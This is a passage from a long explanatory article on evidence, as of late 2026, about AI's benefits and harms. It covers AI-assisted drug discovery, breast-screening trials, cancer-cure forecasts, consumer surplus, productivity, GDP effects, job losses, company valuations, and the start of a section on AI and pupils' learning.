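All this makes it very hard to argue, at the end of 2026, that AI produces nothing new. Sidley couldn't have known about any of it in March, though, and Wierzycka probably wouldn't count a theorem about prime numbers as a benefit "to the world".

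### What counts as discovering a drug

"New drugs" is a vaguer claim, because researchers can use AI at quite different points. It can help them choose a biological target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that a drug should act on. It can design a molecule that acts on a target already chosen. Or it can find a new use for a drug already on sale, which is by far the quickest route to patients because doctors already know the drug's side effects.

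AI's clearest success with medicines came from that last route, years before Sidley spoke. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, searched for an existing drug that might help people with Covid-19. They used software that maps connections between drugs, proteins and diseases, drawn largely from the scientific literature. They wanted a drug that would both make it harder for the virus to enter cells and calm the inflammation that was killing patients, and the search led them to baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis.

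The British RECOVERY trial later tested baricitinib in a randomized trial of 8,156 hospital patients. Researchers assigned patients by chance to receive the drug or not, so that they could attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. Within 28 days, 12% of the patients on baricitinib had died, compared with 14% on usual care alone. The unrounded figures work out to about one fewer death for every 80 patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved this use in May 2022.

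Doctors were trying several anti-inflammatory drugs at the time and might have found baricitinib without the software. Even so, the example shows that AI's gross value, meaning its benefits before subtracting the harms, was above zero well before March 2026. Sidley would have done well to mention it. However, BenevolentAI found a new use for an old drug rather than a new drug.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the leading example of an entirely new drug developed with AI. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar for no known reason and patients slowly lose the ability to breathe. Insilico used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, one of the lead investigators in the drug's trial says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis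 before.

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose in a few dozen people. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A phase 2a trial is a small, early phase 2 trial.

Xu and colleagues published rentosertib's phase 2a trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common on the placebo (71% of patients) as on the lowest dose (72%), and somewhat more common on the two higher doses (83%). The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally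 falls in this disease. Over the 12 weeks, it fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group and rose by 98.4 mL in the group on the highest daily dose.

A rise is encouraging, because the older drugs for this disease mostly slow the decline. But only 18 patients took the top dose and 17 took the placebo. With so few people, the true average change could plausibly be from 11 to 186 mL on the drug and from −116 to 76 mL on the placebo, and those ranges overlap. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that lasts years.

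A larger trial should settle the question. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in phase 3. The company plans to treat about 320 patients for a year at 47 Chinese centres, and the registry's estimated date for the main results is October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The trial is not large for the field. Bristol Myers Squibb tested its lung-fibrosis drug, admilparant, on about 1,255 adults in *ALOFT-IPF*, according to Johnson (2026). The lower dose beat the placebo but the higher dose missed statistical significance, a reminder that late trials can produce odd results even when a drug works.

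### Has anyone approved an AI-designed drug?

By early December 2026 no AI-designed drug appears to have won full approval. AIAIAI.FYI found none approved by the FDA as of October, and its table listed none when last checked on 18 November. Insilico described its September trial as the first phase 3 trial anywhere of a drug from generative AI, the kind that produces new text, images or molecules. This suggests that no regulator outside the US had already approved such a drug.

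The first AI-discovered drug may be approved soon, depending on how the term is defined. Takeda has applied to the FDA for approval of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, and expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027. In its two main trials, around 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the molecule, used machine learning and physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but researchers already knew the target. Nimbus's head of research told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

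Other candidates have failed, as most drug candidates do. BenevolentAI, which had been right about baricitinib, also designed an eczema treatment of its own, but it did no better than a placebo in a phase 2a trial in 2023.

Sidley was right about "new drugs" only if he meant promising molecules in human trials. AI had helped to produce several of those by March, but no new medicine that a doctor could prescribe, and it still hadn't produced one in December. Most people listening to CapeTalk that afternoon would have taken "drugs" to mean medicines that doctors could prescribe.

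### Breast screening

He seems to have left out the best medical evidence of that season, the final results of MASAI, which Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. This Swedish randomized trial of nearly 106,000 women tested AI as an aid to reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer.

Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. Low-scoring mammograms went to one radiologist and high-scoring ones went to two. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. According to an earlier report from the trial, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262 in the standard group, or 5.0 per 1,000. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were barely more common.

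Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. A better test is how many women are diagnosed with breast cancer between screening rounds. These are called interval cancers, and they include the ones that screening missed. The final count was 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

That is 12% fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI support is not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and it did. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers present, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no loss of accuracy for healthy women. The trial did not measure deaths, so nobody can yet say how many lives the software saves, if any. The saving in radiologists' time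 is well established, and many countries are short of radiologists.

### Will AI cure cancer by 2029?

Sidley based most of his argument on a much larger benefit, a cure for cancer, which he expected within about three years, or by about March 2029. In Daily Investor's version, he called it a certainty.

"A cure for cancer" is an awkward thing to predict, because doctors already cure some cancers. Most men with testicular cancer recover, even when it has spread, and so do most children with the most common childhood leukaemia. Others, such as pancreatic cancer, still kill nearly everyone who gets them. Cancers arise from different mutations in different tissues, and the cells within a single tumour also differ, so a drug can kill most of them and leave a few resistant ones to grow back. A more sensible question is whether AI will soon produce a treatment that cures most patients with a common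 cancer that is now incurable.

The record of cancer drugs in general is discouraging. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry body, published a study in 2021 that followed thousands of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020. Of the cancer drugs, 48.8% got from phase 1 to phase 2, 24.6% of those reached phase 3, 47.7% of those got as far as an application for approval, and regulators approved 92.0% of the applications. Multiplying gives the chance that a cancer drug entering its first human trial ends up on the market:

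0.488 × 0.246 × 0.477 × 0.920 = 0.053

or roughly one in 19. Across all diseases, the drugs that made it took 10.5 years on average from the start of phase 1 to approval. The regulators' review accounted for 1.3 of those years and the trials for the rest.

AI might improve these odds. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) examined the early record and found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1. In phase 2 the figure was about 40%, though very few had got that far. Suppose AI-discovered cancer drugs passed phase 1 in 85% of cases and phase 2 in 40%, with the later steps unchanged. Their chance of approval would be 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.477 × 0.920, or about 15%. That would nearly triple the success rate, which would matter a great deal to patients, but about 17 of every 20 drugs would still fail.

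Some drugs go from first patient to approval much faster than average, and sotorasib, a lung cancer pill from the American company Amgen, was about as fast as any. It blocks a faulty version of KRAS, a protein that tells cells to grow. About 13% of patients with the most common type of lung cancer have that fault. Chemists had regarded KRAS as nearly impossible to target until 2013, when a team in San Francisco found a small pocket in it. Amgen gave sotorasib to its first patient in August 2018. In phase 2, tumours shrank substantially in 36% of 124 patients, and in half of those patients the effect lasted ten months or more. The FDA approved the drug based on those results on 28 May 2021, 33 months after the first patient received it, without waiting for a phase 3 trial.

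A drug that entered its first human trial in the month Sidley spoke and moved at that speed would win approval in December 2028, just inside his deadline. But sotorasib is not a cure. In the phase 3 trial, patients on the pill went 5.6 months on average before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 4.5 months on standard chemotherapy, and they did not live longer overall. In December 2023 the FDA declined to convert the early approval to a full one.

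Even approval doesn't make a drug available immediately. Celcuity won approval for a breast cancer drug in July 2026, but its shares fell by nearly 20% after it revealed that the launch would be late, Alvarado (2026) reported in *Celcuity gains FDA approval for closely-watched breast cancer drug*.

A more basic problem with the three-year timeline is that doctors usually want to see patients free of cancer for about five years, and longer for some cancers, before they talk of a cure. Even if the first patients had received a perfect drug on the day of Sidley's interview, nobody could say with confidence by March 2029 that it had cured them.

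### The case for optimism

AI may still transform cancer treatment over a longer period, and some well-informed people think it will. Amodei, whose remarks at Davos were more careful than Sidley's, suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and that this might cut cancer deaths by 95% or more. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in people believing this, but he did address the objection that trials are slow. He argued that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes thousands of patients. If a drug worked very well, a small trial would be enough to detect the effect quickly.

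He is right about that for some drugs, and the industry's figures fit this too. Cancer drugs have their lowest pass rate, 24.6%, in phase 2, where researchers get their first good indication of whether a drug works. A badly chosen target is a common reason for failing there. If AI gets better at picking targets, it will save more time than by designing molecules faster. There are promising signs in treatment too. In January 2026 Moderna and Merck reported five-year results for a melanoma vaccine that they make separately for each patient, using an algorithm to choose which tumour mutations to target. In a trial of 157 people, adding the vaccine to a standard drug cut the risk of the cancer returning or the patient dying by 49%.

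Regulators can also speed up their reviews. *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill* (Fidler, 2026) reports that the FDA approved Merck's pill unusually fast in July 2026, under a new voucher programme. But if the review takes 1.3 years out of 10.5, abolishing it would shorten the wait by only about an eighth.

Mathematics offers a different reason not to be too sure. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that AI might help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. Williams reports that skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of 2026. Anyone who had said that an AI-assisted proof was certain that year would have sounded as reckless as Sidley did about cancer.

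The two cases differ, though, in how quickly people can check an answer. A computer checked the whole Riemann proof in under half an hour. To check rentosertib, doctors have to recruit about 320 people, treat each of them for a year and measure their breathing, and more intelligence can't shorten that year. AI may well find the crucial molecule before 2029, if it hasn't already, but showing that it cures people will very probably take longer. Sidley was wrong to claim "certainty", and his three years look very unlikely, but it is reasonable to expect AI to contribute a lot to cancer treatment over the next 10 or 20 years.

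If Sidley is right about a cure for cancer, it would surely be worth "the money spent", as he told CapeTalk. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, and investors have paid far more for much less. But Wierzycka's complaint on the podcast was about harm to people's minds and friendships, not about money. A cure might be worth that harm too, but Sidley would have to argue that, and explain why the cure requires the harm. The results from AlphaFold, rentosertib and the Swedish mammogram software didn't require AI to befriend children. The Riemann proof is a harder case because it came from Claude, which millions of people chat with every day.

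## How much economic value has AI produced, and who receives it?

Sidley's best examples came from laboratories, but most people who use AI ask a chatbot for information or for help with an email. Economists' estimates of what such everyday uses are worth in the United States range from almost nothing to well over $100 billion a year, mainly because they measure different things. For example, a free chatbot can be worth a lot to its users without adding to any company's profits, and building a data centre can raise a country's GDP before anyone uses it.

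Wierzycka accepts that AI brings gains, including in productivity. In June, when she spoke to van Niekerk of a "mass dislodgement of entry-level jobs", she objected largely to who gets the money and at whose expense.

### The price of a month without chatbots

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. If a chatbot is worth R300 a month to someone who pays R100, the surplus is R200. Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so economists can't learn much about the surplus from prices. Instead, they ask people how much money they would accept to stop using chatbots.

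In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person saw only one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each sum let the researchers estimate how many users valued a month of the tools at more than that sum.

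Suppose there are ten users, and the smallest monthly payments they would accept are $0, $1, $2, $5, $10, $12, $40, $130, $500 and $500. The total is $1,200 a month, or $14,400 a year. The average is $120 a month, but the median, which splits the group in half, is $11. The two users at $500 account for five-sixths of the total.

The real results were about as lopsided. The average was $124.50 a month and the median about $11.40, meaning half of American users would have given up chatbots for a month for that amount or less. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. The newest figure, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. All of the growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

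These figures are uncertain because nobody actually gave up a chatbot or received money, and people don't always do what they tell a survey. The average also depends heavily on the roughly 12% of respondents who refused even $500. The researchers counted them as valuing AI at exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50. If they would really have required $1,000, the average would be about $185. If half of them would really have accepted $50, it would be about $97.

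The question is also about the payment one person would need to give up AI while everyone else keeps it, whereas Wierzycka wants to delete it for everyone. This difference matters for social media. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month on their own, but would on average have paid $28 for all the students at their university, themselves included, to leave. Many of them were on TikTok mainly because the others were. The effect is probably weaker for chatbots, which are useful even to someone who knows no other users, but an office worker might want a large payment to give up AI mostly because colleagues who kept it would get ahead.

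Consumer surplus therefore supports Sidley's claim that AI's gross value is well above zero, but it is much weaker evidence about AI's net value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not counted harms such as digital addiction and the loss of expertise, or possible benefits such as faster scientific discovery.

They put the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft from these tools at about $14 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of the surplus they found among American users alone. So far the companies have captured only a small part of what their chatbots are worth to the public. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), had a similar gap, with $97 billion of surplus in 2024 against $7 billion of American revenue.

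No one seems to have run the experiment in South Africa. Microsoft estimated that about a fifth of working-age South Africans were using AI in late 2025, compared with more than half of American adults in surveys from the same period, so the surplus per head is presumably much smaller there.

### Time saved at work

Almost half of the Americans in the March survey also used AI for their jobs, where its benefits are easier to test. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, describes research that now includes randomized trials and natural experiments in customer support, programming, legal analysis, writing and education.

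The best-known disappointing result comes from METR, a Californian organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower because they spent time writing instructions, waiting, and checking or discarding its output. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

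That result is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and the programmers who had taken part the first time now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, though the data also fit a slight slowdown. The true gain was probably larger, because many participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were likely to be the ones where it helped most. Models have improved a lot since then. The original experiment still shows that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is saving them time, which casts doubt on surveys that rely on their opinion.

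A much larger randomized trial found a clear but modest gain. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues gave a random half of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies access to Microsoft's AI assistant, which was built into their email, documents and meetings. After three months, the workers who used it were spending two hours a week less on email and working less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or type of work people did. The time saved is worth having, but it went into the workers' evenings or other parts of their day, so it would be hard to find in their employers' accounts. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft.

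Beginners may gain more from AI than experts. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that introduced an AI assistant for its customer-support staff in stages. They found that staff with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers became faster and better, while the best ones gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. This evidence suggests that AI should make junior staff more attractive to employers, the opposite of what Wierzycka expects.

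### Why so few companies see a profit

Executives report far smaller effects than these trials suggest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, yet 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed how many people they employed. The sample is unusually good for a business survey because central banks helped to recruit the executives and nobody paid them to answer.

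The executives' own habits may explain part of the result. More than two-thirds of them used AI in a typical week, but on average for only an hour and a half. They forecast that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives forecast 2.25%. These forecasts are guesses that may reflect shared news coverage, and Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity.

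Later surveys in 2026 were slightly more favourable to AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, also surveyed American executives, who reported productivity gains, though the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) reports that only 37% of companies see the improvement in their profits. The lowest figure, 3%, comes from *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) and is the share of organisations that say they have met their goals for productivity and savings, so a company that hoped to save 30% and saved 10% would be among the other 97%.

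The most famous figure of this kind, that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project. It is weak evidence for "zero value". The researchers drew on 52 interviews, 153 questionnaires from business leaders at conferences, and public information on about 300 AI projects, and they warned that their figures were only roughly accurate.

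The 95% failure figure also consists mostly of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of every 100 organisations, according to the report, about 60 had looked into AI tools made for a specific task, 20 had run a pilot, and 5 had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. Among those that ran a pilot, 5 in 20 succeeded, and that 25% rate is fairly ordinary for a new kind of business software.

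Ordinary chatbots did better in the same report. About 40% of organisations had deployed one, and employees at more than 90% of the companies were using chatbots for work, often through personal accounts without their employers' knowledge. Any gains from that use would not have appeared as a return on the company's investment. NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, and the report recommended agents as a solution.

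Savings on individual tasks rarely become profits, partly because work piles up elsewhere. According to *Rachunek za iluzję. 90 proc. firm nie widzi zysków z AI* (2026), an account in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita of a report by the consultancy Bain, programmers with AI complete 21% more tasks, but people take 91% longer to review the code. If every change has to wait for a reviewer, customers don't get their software any sooner.

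According to the same account, 90% of firms only buy chatbot subscriptions for their staff and see no effect on profit. The other 10% redesign how they work, and their operating profits before depreciation rise by 10% to 25%. For each dollar they spend on AI, they spend about four on reorganising, sorting out their data and training people. Bain sells advice on reorganisation, and well-run firms may be more likely both to reorganise and to make money, so the 25% isn't a reliable forecast for other firms. But factories likewise had to rearrange their machines before they could benefit fully from electric motors, which took decades.

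Competition is another reason. Wierzycka told van Niekerk that Sygnia now develops software much faster, and that clients will ask for lower fees as a result. She expects the same with medicines, because cheaper research should lower both drug prices and drugmakers' profits. If she is right, much of the benefit will reach customers as lower prices, and executives will keep reporting that AI has done little for them. That would be in tension with her fear that a few people will end up with everything.

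### Imported chips and GDP

AI companies and their suppliers are spending heavily on data centres. Thompson argues in *How AI Conquered the US Economy* that American growth would be meagre without this spending. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated in 2025 that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year.

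His latest estimate is far lower. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts the effect of the data-centre boom at about 0.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. The difference is mostly due to imports. A country's gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of what it produces within its borders, and statisticians usually work it out from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

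Suppose a data centre in Texas costs $100 million, including $75 million for imported chips and other equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so American GDP rises by $25 million. Imports are subtracted because the investment figure includes equipment made in Taiwan or elsewhere, which counts towards those countries' GDP. The subtraction doesn't mean that imports are bad for the economy.

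By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75% of this extra spending, or about one percentage point of GDP, went on imported equipment. He then used the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the economy to compare the United States with and without the boom. The model includes indirect effects, such as higher interest rates, which discourage house building.

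Rising share prices had about as large an effect, because people feel richer and spend more when their investments rise. Including this effect brings the total to about 0.6% of GDP, or around $200 billion a year. It also lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman points out that these estimates come from one model, and that the gains could disappear if share prices fell.

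None of this measures how useful AI is. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether it later proves useful or stands empty. Economists measure the benefit of using AI by looking at productivity, or output per hour of work, which Furman deliberately left out. He thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Other economists have argued about this all year. In February Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, again because of imports. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson replied that the productivity take-off was finally visible. Officials had just cut their estimate of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while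 output had kept growing well. This implied that each worker had produced more, and Brynjolfsson put productivity growth for the year at about 2.7%, nearly twice the average of the previous decade.

His arithmetic is sound, but productivity can rise for many reasons. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reported in March that Furman had come to agree with Brynjolfsson that AI was contributing. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that a small group of industries accounts for most of the national improvement and AI explains little of it.

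A small effect by 2026 is unsurprising, since 89% of executives see none, but it is a poor guide to the next ten years, about which economists disagree widely. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade, while two economists at Goldman Sachs forecast 1.5 percentage points every year, according to Yotzov and colleagues. Acemoglu's upper limit now looks too low, because he based it on the tasks AI could do profitably when he wrote, and Carollo and colleagues note that new models can complete increasingly long tasks.

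South Africa imports nearly all its AI. When a Johannesburg company pays for ChatGPT, the subscription counts as an import and the revenue goes to California, though the company keeps whatever time it saves. The national accounts would therefore support Wierzycka's February warning about imported AI. But a country is still better off importing a useful tool than going without it, as with insulin or tractors.

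### The missing jobs

Wierzycka's claim about jobs got its most striking support in November, from a joint study by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and would have had about 33.4 million if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The missing 1.5 million are people companies never hired, rather than people they dismissed. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

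The study's researchers caution that AI may not be the whole explanation. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and many companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. White-collar employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT came out, and as late as February 2024 just 5% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. AI can't have eliminated many jobs when so few employers used it, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI has prolonged it.

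The evidence about young people is better. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow workers in jobs that AI can do much of, such as programming and customer service. They compared these with jobs that AI barely affects, within the same firm and the same month. This cancels out the effect of anything that hits both kinds of job, such as a company-wide hiring freeze caused by high interest rates. After this adjustment, the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady.

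That is a good design, but it isn't a randomized trial. A software company that had hired too many junior programmers in 2021 would cut back on programmers in particular, and in the comparison this would wrongly look like an effect of AI. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI is widespread, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the whole economy barely changed. Rzeczpospolita reports that in Bain's survey, junior developers fell from about a third of engineering teams to less than a fifth.

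This looks odd given that beginners gained most from AI in the customer-support experiment. But if a novice with AI can do the work of someone with two years' experience, a manager can either hire more novices or give their routine tasks to the software and keep experienced staff to check its work. American software firms seem to have done more of the second. That may leave them short of experienced staff later, because today's experienced staff learned the job by doing those routine tasks.

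Wider studies find much smaller effects. Researchers writing for Brookings compared the mix of occupations in the US before and after ChatGPT and found broad stability over 33 months. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or employment in Denmark up to 2024. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), concludes that the overall effect is likely small but that AI may be partly to blame for a tough market for new graduates. These results don't contradict the payroll study, because workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of any country's workforce and could do very badly without much effect on the national figures.

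Sidley conceded on the radio that translators were losing work, and the evidence that AI is the cause is strongest for them. Ole Teutloff and colleagues studied advertisements on an online platform for freelancers before and after ChatGPT appeared. Demand for writing and translation was 20% to 50% lower than earlier trends would have predicted, with the sharpest fall in short jobs, while demand for machine-learning programmers was 24% higher. Clients can switch from a freelancer to a chatbot quickly, and it is hard to see why interest rates would have reduced demand for translators but not for machine-learning programmers. Machine translation was already hurting translators before ChatGPT. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that between 2010 and 2023 translators' employment grew more slowly in the parts of the US where people used Google Translate more.

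When AI replaces a worker, the customer's savings offset at least part of the worker's loss. Suppose a business in Durban used to pay a local translator R1,000 for a document and now pays an American AI company R100 for an equally good one. The business saves R900. If the translator can earn R600 in the time she would have spent on the document, she is R400 worse off, and South Africa as a whole gains R500. But if she can find no other work and places no value on the free time, she loses the full R1,000 and the country is R100 worse off.

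AI could do more damage in South Africa than in the United States because nearly a third of South Africa's workforce is already unemployed, as are about three in five people under 25 who want work. The country has also spent years attracting call-centre jobs from Britain and elsewhere, mostly for young people, and AI is becoming able to do this kind of work. No South African study comparable to the American ones has turned up, so it is unclear whether these losses have begun. According to Irwin and Brown, the economist Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, argues that governments should concentrate on full employment and use the proceeds of AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. That approach makes particular sense in countries where displaced workers have little chance of finding another job.

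Wierzycka's claim that "mass dislodgement" is already under way goes beyond the evidence. AI has probably taken a good deal of work from freelance translators and writers, and some first jobs from young American programmers and support staff. She may still be right about the future. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries, before counting any jobs that new companies create.

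### A trillion dollars on paper

To show how fast wealth was concentrating, Wierzycka told van Niekerk that Anthropic's valuation had gone from $61 billion to $950 billion in a year, and OpenAI's from $300 billion to $850 billion, which she called "insane numbers".

They are also mostly accurate. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI* that its valuation was $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in late May. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in March 2025 and $852 billion a year later. The "year" she described was about 14 months for Anthropic, and her latest figure for it was slightly too low. By the time she spoke, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in valuation and applied to sell shares to the public.

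A valuation is much less certain than a bank balance. In May Anthropic raised $65 billion by selling just under 7% of the company. The other 93% is worth about $900 billion only if someone would pay the same price for it. Investors pay such prices because they expect large profits, which may not arrive, especially if competition forces AI companies to keep their prices low. Wierzycka thought the valuations were realistic because professional investors set them, rather than an excited public. She then described those investors as "a little bit of a circle", in which companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia invest in AI developers and sell services to them. These arrangements are a reason to trust the valuations less, because a supplier may accept a high share price in return for a large order.

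Stock market gains are easier to confirm, and they are very concentrated. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of all listed American companies since ChatGPT appeared. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

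Some of this money reaches people of modest means. The investors in Anthropic's May round included GIC, which manages Singapore's national reserves. South African pension funds, which are allowed to invest up to 45% of their assets abroad, own shares in Microsoft and Nvidia through index funds. But most South Africans have little or no pension, and even those with a good one could not buy shares in Anthropic or OpenAI while the companies' valuations were multiplying. Access to free chatbots is spread far more widely than ownership of the shares. A student in Soweto with a phone can use much the same tool as a banker in New York, and in the Stanford survey, income was only weakly related to how much people valued it.

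## Do pupils learn more or less when they use AI?

Sidley credits AI with better results in schools. Daily Investor reports that Wierzycka, by contrast, said on the podcast, "You do not learn," and that people who get used to answers popping up become "stupider". In June she returned to the subject with van Niekerk, asking where the learning is if ChatGPT does a child's homework, "including science and maths".

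Randomized trials have produced evidence that pupils learn more when they use AI and evidence that they learn less. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the pupils used the chatbot for and whether they still had it when they took the test. A pupil who scores 90% with ChatGPT open may have learned a great deal or nothing at all, and the only way to find out is to test the pupil again without it. The OECD's 2026 review of digital education, which EdTech Hub's *AI Observatory Waypoint Wednesday* (2026) summarises, likewise concludes that general-purpose chatbots can improve pupils' work on a task without improving their learning, and that tools with a clear teaching purpose are more promising.

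### Why practice has to be hard

Handing mental tasks to tools is called cognitive offloading. People did it long before AI, with shopping lists and satellite navigation, and it is usually sensible. An accountant who lets a spreadsheet add up a column loses nothing, because she wants the total and already knows how to add. Schoolwork is different, because a teacher who sets a quadratic equation already has the solution and sets it only for what the pupil gets from working it out.

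Psychologists understand this best in the case of memory. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage. Some then reread it, while others put it away and wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled 81% of the ideas and the others 75%. A week later, the rereaders recalled 42% and the others 56%. Recalling a fact fixes it in memory better than rereading it does, although recalling is harder and feels less productive at the time.

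Robert Bjork, another psychologist, calls obstacles of this kind "desirable difficulties". A chatbot that supplies the answer removes them, and its clear explanation can make a pupil think she understands something she couldn't reproduce. But pupils who are stuck with nobody to ask don't learn much either, and many are in that position every evening. A chatbot might help them, as a patient tutor would. In theory, then, AI could either help or harm learning, and finding out which it does takes experiments.

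### Three ways to practise maths

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that critics of AI in schools cite most often. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In autumn 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute maths lessons for nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school, covering about 15% of the term's syllabus. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the lessons most fully. A teacher explained a topic and solved examples on the board, and the pupils then practised on set problems. Finally, they put everything away and took an exam on similar problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to try.

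The researchers randomly divided the pupils into three groups, which differed only in how they practised. The first had just their textbooks and notes. The second had GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but with hidden instructions from teachers to give step-by-step hints and never the full answer. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions to the problems.

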